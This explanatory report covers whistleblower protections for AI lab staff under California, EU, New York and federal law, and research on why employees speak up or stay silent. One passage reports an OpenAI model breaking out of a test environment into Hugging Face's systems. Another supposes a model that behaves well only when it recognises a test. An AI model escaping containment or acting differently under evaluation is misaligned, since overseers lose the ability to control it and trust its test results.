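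Several early supporters told the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, that they regretted the change. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that protecting too many people would lead some to misuse the law against companies, and that the labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that break no law, but the Public Press pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already did so. Those laws also cover contractors.

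Industry associations made the opposite complaint in a joint letter that the Assembly committee reproduced. They argued that existing law was enough and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a research field where people disagree about what counts as a risk.

Gandhi's argument has some force for reports to outsiders but very little for internal reports, because a contractor who tells the lab's own safety team about a bad test reveals no secret. Legislators could have protected contractors but limited that protection to internal reports.

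Under the Act, covered employees may report a future danger or a breach of the transparency rules, and neither requires an injury. The Public Press therefore overstates its case on this point when it describes the Act as mostly protecting warnings only after harm has occurred. That reading relies on the definition of critical safety incidents, which determines who counts as a covered employee, not what they may report.

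### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects more people than SB 53 and sets firmer deadlines. An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow up diligently and give feedback within three months. The directive protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives who might suffer because of the report. If an employer harms someone after a report, it must prove that it had other grounds. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

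Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, including its requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Member states must encourage anyone who doesn't fear retaliation to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem, but people may still go directly to an authority.

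The directive sets stricter conditions for protecting people who go public. They are protected if they have already told an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. They are also protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that an authority could not keep them safe from retaliation.

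The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. For the tool's first eight months, however, the directive did not protect people who reported a breach of the AI Act unless the matter also fell under another EU law.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to a healthy risk culture, with examples such as reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year, using anonymous surveys to check whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against workers who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The Code counts negative evaluations as retaliation,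 whereas OpenAI's definition excludes performance management. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The non-retaliation wording is an example of good culture rather than a separate duty. It also concerns people who went to the authorities, so it offers little to someone who only told a manager.

All of this mainly helps staff in European offices. A researcher employed in San Francisco probably could not invoke the directive. Google DeepMind's London staff depend on British law, which protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger but does not generally require employers to run an internal channel.

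### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed protected employees and contractors, according to the California committee. The Public Press reports that the state will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike California's, that wording has no threshold of 50 people, so it suits early warnings better.

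But New York's law, unlike California's, generally protects an employee who goes to a public body only if they have first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent danger and cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

No U.S. federal whistleblower law covers AI safety specifically. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover reports to a supervisor as well as to regulators or Congress. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign away these rights or force them into arbitration.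 The bill would not require any company to run an internal channel.

In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. SB 53 might not have helped much, since the employee would have needed to point to a violation or have grounds to expect a billion dollars of damage or dozens of casualties.

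In June 2026 the bill's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections their best chance of a vote. The standalone bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. In a discouraging sign, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

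### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic went public in November 2026, which brought it under rules that already applied to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

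This lets Anthropic's staff take concerns to directors without relying on the Responsible Scaling Officer or the President, but only concerns about accounting. The committee has no duty under these rules to look into a weak safeguard, and the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about conduct they reasonably believe is securities fraud or a violation of SEC rules. A safety concern might qualify if the company had misled investors. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders that it tests every model in a certain way before release, but had stopped doing so. An employee who knew this and reported it could argue that the law protected them, though they would probably also need to show that the testing mattered to investors.

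The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more generous remedies, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, not employees who have told only their company.

### Inside or outside

| | Inside the company | To a public authority | To the press or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
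| Recipient | A manager, compliance staff or directors | California's attorney general, a federal agency or the EU's AI Office | Anyone |
| Legal protection | Yes under SB 53 and the EU directive, if the belief is reasonable and the subject qualifies | Much the same; SB 53 may not cover reports to members of Congress | None under SB 53; in the EU, only under the directive's conditions |
| Duty to keep company secrets | Rarely a problem if the recipient may see the material | Contracts cannot block protected reports, and federal law allows confidential disclosure of trade secrets to report suspected lawbreaking | Applies in full unless a law protects the disclosure |
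| Speed | Minutes to months | Usually weeks or longer | Hours, once someone publishes |
| Power to act | Can rerun a test or hold a launch | Can investigate and seek penalties for a violation; little clear power otherwise | Pressure only |
| What the company can still do | Discipline or dismiss the speaker for reasons it can prove are unrelated | The same, and dispute how the speaker obtained or shared documents | Dismiss the speaker and sue over confidential material |

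Reporting internally first makes sense for most concerns. Colleagues already know what a test measures, which a regulator would have to learn. LawAI doubts that California's agencies have the expertise, and notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate where nobody has broken a law, so an official who receives a report of a lawful but reckless decision may be unable to act on it. An internal report also leaves a record that the company knew about the concern.

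A legal requirement to report internally first would force an employee who suspects executives of hiding something to alert them, giving them time to restrict access to the evidence. Company lawyers could also dispute whether the employee told the right supervisor, was clear enough, and waited long enough. New York's exceptions reduce the danger, but someone deciding whether to risk their job has to predict how a judge would apply them. California and the EU have the better rule, which lets employees report externally without reporting internally first. That option also gives managers a reason to answer internal reports properly.

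People who report concerns externally also risk being identified. LawAI criticises California for not guaranteeing anonymity or confidentiality to people who go to the state. The Assembly committee's analysis suggests a partial exception for callers to the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, whose identities officials must keep confidential, but only during the initial review.

### The outdated test under these laws

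Suppose the researcher with the stale bioweapons result works in California for a large developer. They are almost certainly a covered employee, but it is harder to determine what they can reasonably believe on Tuesday, two days before the launch.

The researcher would struggle to allege a specific and substantial danger unless the old score was close to the threshold, and it is no more certain that the company has breached its safety framework. SB 53 also requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, and presenting the old result there as the new model's could be misleading. But that summary may not come out until Thursday, and the Act protects reports that a developer "has violated" the rules. A court might well protect a warning about an impending violation, but the researcher's legal position will be stronger on Friday, when a warning is less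 useful. Section 1102.5 offers some help before then, because it protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law. This might cover a refusal to sign launch documents that the researcher knows to be false.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A number that someone copied across by mistake may qualify. Once the researcher has told a manager about the error, the company would struggle to use that excuse.

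SB 53 also protects reports to someone with authority over the researcher, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The manager qualifies, and the colleague who ran the test probably does too. At least under section 1102.5, a report of lawbreaking is protected even if the manager already knew about it. According to the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Adopts Broader Definition of “Disclosure” Under State Whistleblower Law*, the court settled this in the case of a nightclub employee who had complained to the owner about unpaid shifts.

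Raising the concern at the launch review should be safe if the people running the review can order a new test. Posting it in a company-wide channel is riskier because most readers lack that authority, and so is telling an ombudsperson who cannot investigate. If the researcher uses the anonymous channel, the first monthly update could arrive weeks after the launch. The researcher could also go to the attorney general on Tuesday without telling anyone at work, but the same doubts about whether the concern qualifies would apply, and the office is very unlikely to act by Thursday.

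In New York, the researcher would normally have to tell a supervisor before going to the state. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not help, because one wrong number in a launch document is unlikely to amount to fraud on shareholders. A colleague in Dublin could use the directive if the stale test breached the AI Act. If any of them went to a journalist on Wednesday, SB 53 would not protect them. A test result that might still be valid would hardly count as an imminent danger under the directive.

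## Theories of why employees speak up or stay silent

Policies and laws affect what happens to employees after they speak up, but employees decide whether to speak up based on what they expect to happen. Economists and management scholars have theorised about that decision since at least 1970. Their theories were mostly about customers, civil servants and corporate staff, so applying them to AI labs takes some guesswork.

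### Why easy exit can weaken voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). A customer exits by buying elsewhere, and an employee by resigning. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had considered exit as generally requiring no sacrifice unless the person felt loyal, while voice usually takes time, effort and perhaps money. Few people will bother to complain if leaving is easy.

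The first people to leave also tend to be those who would have argued hardest. Hirschman's original example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most determined critics. Similarly, if the researchers most worried about safety can get a job at a rival within a week, a lab may end up with staff who rarely object. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's ideas, describes exit as an ambiguous signal and voice as "rich in information". The lab's managers may not find out why the researchers left, because they can put a resignation down to a rival's pay offer.

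Loyal employees stay longer than they would if they only compared their job with others, and meanwhile they try to improve things. Managers have a reason to listen because these employees might eventually leave.

The management scholars Near and Miceli predicted nearly the opposite in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper on whistleblowing. They expected employees with other jobs available to report more wrongdoing, because they depend less on their employer. They also thought a company had less freedom to punish someone it couldn't easily replace. Both points apply to an AI researcher whom rival labs would hire at once.

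An outside job offer makes it safer for a researcher to argue and more attractive to leave. It's unclear from theory alone which effect is larger, but it probably depends on what the researcher wants. A researcher looking for an employer they can respect will move, but one who wants a particular model tested properly gains little by moving, because the old lab can still release it. Hirschman saw the same problem in public education, where parents who move their child to a private school still live among the people the public school taught. Many AI safety concerns also involve consequences that researchers can't escape by leaving, which gives them a reason to stay and argue that a dissatisfied customer doesn't have.

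*Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman's theory, argues that leaders respond to members who can leave easily and to members who cannot leave at all, but less to those in between. On that view, the employees with the least influence may be those who could leave but would lose something valuable, such as unvested shares or a work visa.

Loyalty may encourage employees to speak up only to a point. *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing*, which surveyed a national sample of management accountants, found that the moderately committed were more inclined to report wrongdoing than the least or most committed. The study measured intentions, which carry none of the risk of actually reporting, but its finding is a reason to doubt that a lab's most devoted employees will be the ones to object.

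### How a whole company goes quiet

Hirschman wrote about individuals choosing between two options. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 theory, Morrison and Milliken asked why nearly everyone in a company might keep quiet about a problem they all know exists. They called this organizational silence and blamed it largely on managers.

"Organizational Silence" (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) attributes employees' silence partly to managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many managers also hold unstated beliefs: that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company. Managers who think this way ask for little feedback, keep decisions to themselves and treat objections as resistance to change. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is "dangerous and/or futile". Executives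 may then mistake the silence for consensus.

The employees' conclusion can be exaggerated. Morrison and Milliken gave the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues assume that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and soon people generally believe that the company punishes critics. The manager may have had a good reason, but the colleagues will probably never hear it. Employees at a lab can therefore become afraid to speak up even if the lab has never retaliated against anyone.

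Morrison and Milliken expected silence to develop more easily under a long-serving top management team, in a hierarchy with many levels, and among similar people who depend on each other's work. The last condition describes many research teams. Rapid hiring should make silence less likely to develop, since employees need time to form a shared view of management.

### Rules that employees bring with them

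Some of the reluctance may have little to do with the current managers. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs, usually unexamined, that employees hold about when it is dangerous or improper to speak up. In interviews at a large corporation, the first of their four studies, they found that such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the research, lists five of them:

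- The boss will identify with the project and take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

All five could apply to the researcher who found the outdated bioweapons test. The manager is responsible for the launch, and the researcher can't show that the new model is dangerous. Reporting to Compliance means going over the manager's head, other people attend the launch review, and the manager writes the performance ratings.

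People who follow these rules may not feel afraid. According to the study quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) wrote that employees absorb these beliefs over time from their dealings with authority. New staff could therefore arrive at a lab with habits from an earlier job that a well-written reporting policy would do little to change.

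According to the summary in From the pages, including the five beliefs significantly improved the researchers' explanation of why employees stay silent. Silence could also partly cause the beliefs, if people who have kept quiet adopt them to justify it.

### Four decisions in a row

Near and Miceli treated whistleblowing as a process and counted reports inside a company as well as external ones. An observer first decides whether an activity is illegal, immoral or illegitimate, and then whether to report it. If they do, the organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can start again if, for instance, an ombudsperson fails to resolve the problem and the employee goes public.

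The order of the two decisions matters when designing a reporting system. A researcher who can't decide whether an old test result counts as wrongdoing never reaches the second decision, whether to report it, so a clear written rule about which version to test would help, but a better reporting line wouldn't. At the second decision, employees need to know where to report, and they consider how serious the problem is, whether a report would work and how reporting would hurt them.

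Near and Miceli's insistence that every case follows these steps in order seems too strict. A manager can drop a critic from the next meeting the same afternoon the critic speaks up, before anyone has decided whether to rerun the test.

### Fear, futility and a worked example

Employees may keep quiet because they fear punishment or because they think nothing will change. Near and Miceli gave more weight to the second reason, arguing that possible retaliation "becomes irrelevant" if a report seems bound to fail. They cited a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness among their most important considerations, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. A 2009 survey cited in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015) also found futility to be a more common reason than fear, by 26% to 20%.

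In interviews with 40 employees, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin found that people most often kept quiet because they feared being labeled negatively and damaging relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would be futile was the third most common reason, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Someone who considered nothing else would speak up if:

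chance of changing the decision × value of the change to the speaker > chance of reprisal × cost of the reprisal

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both know about the outdated test. All the numbers here are invented. Each values a rerun of the test at 100 points and would lose 200 points from a reprisal. Each puts the chance of reprisal at 25% for a signed report and 10% for an anonymous one. The only difference is that Ana sees a 40% chance that a report would get the test rerun, while Ben, who has watched the company ignore earlier complaints, sees a 4% chance.

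| Report | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, signed | 40% × 100 = 40 | 25% × 200 = 50 | −10 |
| Ana, anonymous | 40% × 100 = 40 | 10% × 200 = 20 | +20 |
| Ben, signed | 4% × 100 = 4 | 25% × 200 = 50 | −46 |
| Ben, anonymous | 4% × 100 = 4 | 10% × 200 = 20 | −16 |

Anonymity improves both balances by 30 points because it reduces the expected loss. This is enough for Ana to speak up, but not for Ben. He would need to see at least a 20% chance of success before an anonymous report was worthwhile, and anonymity doesn't raise his estimate of that chance. Even perfect anonymity would leave him only 4 points ahead, so he would still keep quiet if he valued the evening spent writing the report at 5 points. The lab would do better to show him cases in which a report led to a new test.

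Anonymity can reduce the expected gain, since an unsigned report may be taken less seriously and investigators may be unable to question its author. If anonymity halved Ana's chance of success to 20%, her balance would fall to zero.

The risk of speaking up and the chance of changing a decision also affect each other. Milliken and colleagues argued that the social consequences of speaking up can reduce employees' influence. If managers stop inviting a researcher to meetings because she raised a concern, she has suffered a reprisal and is also less likely to change the next decision. Some people may therefore keep quiet about an outdated test so that managers will listen to them about a more serious problem later.

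### Why uncertain risks are harder to raise

Near and Miceli expected people to report a problem more often when they could verify it and it was clearly wrong and serious. For example, if a lab's rules require a test on the final model and the team tested an older one, anyone with access to the records can verify the problem. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, supported this expectation with a survey of nearly 8,600 employees at 15 organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and the evidence was convincing.

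Suppose instead that Ana suspects the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and her evidence is a handful of odd transcripts. She can't prove that she is right, and there may be no rule for her to cite. If she believes that employees need solid data before they speak up, she will wait until she has some. Burris et al. (2022), in *Agency to Implement Voice*, proposed that employees speak up partly to get a problem corrected, so it also matters whether the listener can act. Perhaps only three people at the lab both understand the transcripts and have enough authority to delay the launch.

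An employee who raises a concern may annoy her manager immediately, while the harm she is warning about might come years later and affect strangers. If the lab takes precautions and nothing goes wrong, nobody will know whether her warning was correct, and she may get a reputation for raising false alarms.

If Ana counted the harm to everyone, even a tiny chance of preventing a disaster could outweigh her career, so the calculation would favor speaking up about almost any risk of catastrophe. But the calculation uses how much the speaker values the change, and many people who sincerely care about humanity still give their own job a lot of weight.

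When only a few people have seen the evidence, adding detail makes Ana's report more convincing but also easier to trace. If only she and one colleague have read the transcripts, a manager guessing at random would identify her half the time. The colleague could also come under suspicion for a report they didn't write.

### Where the theories conflict

A hiring freeze across the AI industry would be a useful test of two theories. If Hirschman is right that people speak up less when leaving is easy, unhappy researchers should raise more concerns during a freeze. If Near and Miceli are right that dependence on an employer discourages speaking up, researchers should raise fewer. Fewer concerns wouldn't refute Hirschman outright, though, because he also thought that the threat of leaving makes speaking up more effective.

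Morrison and Milliken's theory would be hard to defend if a company's employees stayed silent for years under managers who welcomed bad news. Detert and Edmondson's account could explain that silence, because employees could have learned their caution elsewhere. But if people started speaking freely within weeks of getting a new manager, ingrained beliefs could hardly have been the main obstacle. If two teams under the same executives differed sharply in how freely they spoke up, the immediate manager would probably matter more than the company-wide climate that Morrison and Milliken described.

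Near and Miceli expected men to report wrongdoing more often than women, partly because men dominated the published cases, but this prediction looks doubtful. A BusinessDay article, drawing on a survey of 439 full-time workers, calls it a myth that women withhold more information than men. The survey covered withheld input in general, so it doesn't settle who reports wrongdoing more often.

Near and Miceli also cited two studies in which willingness to file another complaint depended on whether managers' attitudes seemed to have changed and was not closely linked to retaliation. People considering another complaint have presumably made one before, so these studies would have missed anyone too frightened to make a first complaint and may understate how much fear matters.

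### Duty, anger, friendship and identity

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid*, the more courage people think an act requires, the less often it happens. The calculation would predict that, but it explains less well why some people go ahead when the odds are poor.

Some employees speak up because they see it as their job. Near and Miceli pointed out that auditors and ombudspersons may have an official duty to report wrongdoing. The same could be said of someone a lab pays to find flaws in its models. People with such a duty can still face retaliation. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who alleged that his employer had transferred him against his will after he reported overpriced aircraft parts.

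Anger often develops after an employee first speaks up. In case studies that Near and Miceli cite, most corporate whistleblowers had considered themselves very loyal and first raised the problem internally. They reported it outside the company after it rebuffed and punished them. By then, an employee may care more about holding someone to account than about the chance of success.

Friendship can keep employees silent or help them speak up. Ana might say nothing about the outdated test because the colleague who copied the number is a friend, even if she fears no reprisal and expects the lab to listen. But one study that Near and Miceli cite found that nearly all the whistleblowers had emotional support from family or friends.

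Hirschman came to think he had underrated voice, partly because speaking up, normally a burden, can become a benefit when people value taking part. A researcher who joined a lab to make AI safer may feel that keeping quiet about a bad test would defeat the purpose of being there. A calculation of whether to speak up could include self-respect, but unless someone measured its importance to the researcher before the decision, the calculation would fit whatever the researcher did.

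## Experiments on conformity, and loyalty pressure in mission-driven labs

It is hard to tell why someone at a company kept quiet. A researcher who says nothing about an outdated test may fear her manager, expect to be ignored, or have begun to doubt herself because everyone else seems satisfied. In experiments, psychologists can vary one of these pressures at a time. But most of their subjects have been students who had never met, whereas people at an AI lab may have worked together for years and joined for the same cause.

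### One person against a unanimous group

The psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male college students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Only one member of each group was a real subject. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The subject sat near the end, so he heard most of the others answer before he did.

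Asch's 123 subjects chose the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, whereas people who compare such lines without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group's wrong answer, while some did on nearly every trial. A few agreed with the group even when the lines differed by seven inches. Asch warned against too gloomy a reading, and nearly two-thirds of the answers were correct.

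Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some of those who gave way had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was mistaken but went along anyway, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. At a lab, these people would need different kinds of help. A researcher who is hiding a doubt might use an anonymous reporting line, but one who has talked herself out of it no longer has a concern to report.

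Subjects erred 3.6% of the time when facing one opponent, 13.6% when facing two and 31.8% when facing three. Beyond three, the error rate barely changed, even with 15 opponents. If the same holds at work, three colleagues who agree at a launch review put about as much pressure on a doubter as a full staff meeting would.

When one other person gave the right answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. In another version, the dissenter chose a line that was even further off than the group's choice, and the error rate still fell to 9%. So a colleague who raises a mistaken objection at a launch review may make it easier for the next person to mention the outdated test.

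Asch also tested what happened when subjects lost their ally. If the ally joined the majority after six trials, subjects gave way about as often as people who had been alone from the start. If the ally left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. By analogy, a worried researcher may be more likely to give way when an ally adopts management's view than when the ally resigns. The analogy is loose, because subjects had no reason to see the ally's departure as a protest or a punishment, as colleagues might see a resignation.

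### Replications, and two failures

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, gathered 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. It tended to be higher in countries where people put the group before the individual. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce Asch's result with British students around 1980 and called it a "child of its time", and a variant with Canadian students in 1990 also produced no conformity. But other British teams found about as much conformity as Asch had. Bond and Smith also pointed out that Asch's own estimate had a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so a somewhat lower figure elsewhere needs no special explanation.

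The effect has held up well since. *The power of social influence* reports a 2021 replication by Franzen and Mader with 202 students in Bern and five confederates per group. The students gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, the figure fell to 25%.

Franzen and Mader then asked the students yes-or-no questions about politics, which resemble judgements about AI safety more than lines do because they can't be settled by measurement. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed that they should, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader acknowledged that the students may rarely have thought about these questions. A researcher who has spent months on biological risk evaluations should be harder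 to sway about them.

High stakes may not protect people from conformity when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified suspects while two others gave the same wrong answer. The chance of a $20 prize roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. This could be a fluke, since each condition had so few people, but it makes sense that someone who badly wants to be right and can't tell what the right answer is will look at what others think. Many launch decisions involve important questions that are hard to answer, such as whether five weeks of post-training could have pushed a model over a danger threshold.

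### Obeying, refusing and reporting

Asch's subjects had nowhere to report anything. An experiment at VU University in Amsterdam gave people that option.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students to name a few fellow students, then said he wanted to repeat a study of sensory deprivation. He said that the earlier participants had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that he had ignored two who asked to stop. He wanted each student to write an enthusiastic message urging the people they had named to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a university research committee.

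The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do, and what the average student would do.

| Response | What 149 students did | What 138 others predicted for themselves | What those 138 predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and reported nothing | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused to write it | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
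| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

Nearly two-thirds of the students who imagined the situation expected to report the experimenter, but fewer than one in ten of those who faced it did. This is a reason to discount people's confidence that they would speak up, including the confidence of safety researchers who have never had to.

The students had much of what a good reporting system is supposed to offer: an anonymous form in the room, time to think, and nobody who could fire them. But they knew that the committee was already reviewing the study, so some may reasonably have left the matter to it. Employees do much the same when they assume that the safety team has seen a problem.

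Of the 14 students who reported the study, nine had first written the message. Someone who does what the boss asks may therefore still object to it, and a manager who sees only cooperation can't tell. Most of the 21 who refused without reporting seemed to lose interest afterwards in what was going on around them, and the researchers thought some might not have realised that they could do anything more. A researcher who declines to sign off on a stale result could also wrongly think she can do nothing more, and the launch may go ahead with somebody else's signature.

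None of the six personality traits the researchers measured distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't. But with only 35 people in the last two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The 77% compliance rate is specific to this set-up. *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) reported an earlier experiment by two of the same psychologists, in which the experimenter ordered people to make increasingly hostile comments to another participant. Only 30% obeyed to the end. Insulting someone directly is perhaps harder than writing a cheerful message to people who aren't there. If so, that is bad news for AI labs, where the people a bad decision might hurt are nearly always somewhere else.

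### Real dissenters and appointed ones

A company worried about conformity could appoint someone to argue against each launch. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had long doubted that such devil's advocates work as well as people who really disagree, and tested the comparison in two experiments.

In the first, groups of four used computers to consider how much compensation an injured person should receive. The real participants all favoured a low sum. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum out of apparent conviction. In others, the same member made the same arguments, word for word, after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Nemeth described the result in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People who faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts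 defending their original view and became surer of themselves.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate in group discussions of a management problem. The group did not know what the first kind believed, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third agreed with it. The third kind differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked for the dissent, yet only the sincere dissenter led people to come up with more solutions. Nemeth's explanation is that someone playing a role shows no courage, and that nobody can hope to change that person's mind.

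Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found devil's advocates more useful than Nemeth's team did. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. They were less likely to keep backing a losing option when they had a devil's advocate and their members had started out with different preferences. An appointed critic may therefore help bring out disagreement that already exists. Nemeth's team instead counted thoughts and solutions, and more ideas don't necessarily lead to a better decision.

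Nemeth is also sceptical of red-teaming, as another attempt to imitate dissent, but her objection seems less convincing for red-teaming in AI labs. A red-teamer who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent can show colleagues the transcript, and it doesn't matter whether anyone assigned her the task. An appointed critic who argues at a launch review that a score is too close to the threshold can offer only an argument, so a lab would probably do better to invite the researcher who is actually worried.

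### Strangers and colleagues

Franzen and Mader noted as a limitation that their participants were strangers. They did not know whether friends would put more pressure on one another or tolerate more dissent, and the few experiments on this question have had conflicting results.

*Differences in Conformity among Friends and Strangers* reports two experiments. In the first, students listened to static and tried to tell whether it contained a tone, while three others gave wrong answers. The students went along with strangers more often than with friends. In the second, which used a beam of light, one friend influenced people about as much as one stranger, but five friends influenced them less than five strangers did. *Group composition and conforming behavior in Japanese students* (Williams and Sogon, 1984) found that subjects conformed more in familiar groups, such as their own university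 sports clubs. Mori and Arai, also in Japan, tested people who knew one another and found that the women conformed but the men did not, though only 26 people took part. According to The Psychologist, they argued that conformity among acquaintances is more important to study, because people seldom make decisions among total strangers.

One possible explanation is that friendship makes disagreement safer, while belonging to a club makes it riskier. A research team is both a group of friends and a club, so either result could apply to it.

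Hour-long experiments also leave out most of what distinguishes colleagues from strangers. Asch's subjects could walk away afterward, but Ana, the researcher with doubts about the outdated test, will need the evaluation team's help next month, and the people at the launch review may someday decide on her promotion. This should make her more cautious than a student in an experiment. But unlike Asch's subjects, she can talk to a colleague privately before the meeting, and one conversation might give her the kind of ally who made it much easier for them to disagree with the group.

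Colleagues also have track records. If the head of evaluations has been right in 19 of their last 20 disagreements, Ana has a good reason to defer to him on the twenty-first. An observer who saw her back down would find it hard to tell whether she had given in to pressure or learned something. It was easy to tell in Asch's experiment because everybody could see the lines.

### Black sheep and loyal critics

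Groups whose members care strongly about belonging raise a further question, and psychologists have two findings that seem to point in opposite directions.

The black sheep effect is the tendency to judge a member of one's own group more harshly than an outsider for the same bad behavior. The usual explanation is that only a member threatens the group's good image. If the effect is real, a lab's staff might forgive a journalist for criticism that they would hold against a colleague.

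The evidence is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) noted that many of the original experiments were very small, including one that divided 37 people among four groups. They reported six new studies in France and the United States with a total of 1,132 participants. In one, Americans read about a fight between American and Australian basketball fans and judged whichever side had started it. Across the six studies, people on average judged insiders and outsiders almost identically, with a difference of about a hundredth of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06).

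This is good evidence against a general tendency to punish insiders more. It is less informative about close teams, because reading about a rowdy fan from one's own country is a weak test of group loyalty. None of the six studies involved a colleague who might delay a project the participants had spent a year on.

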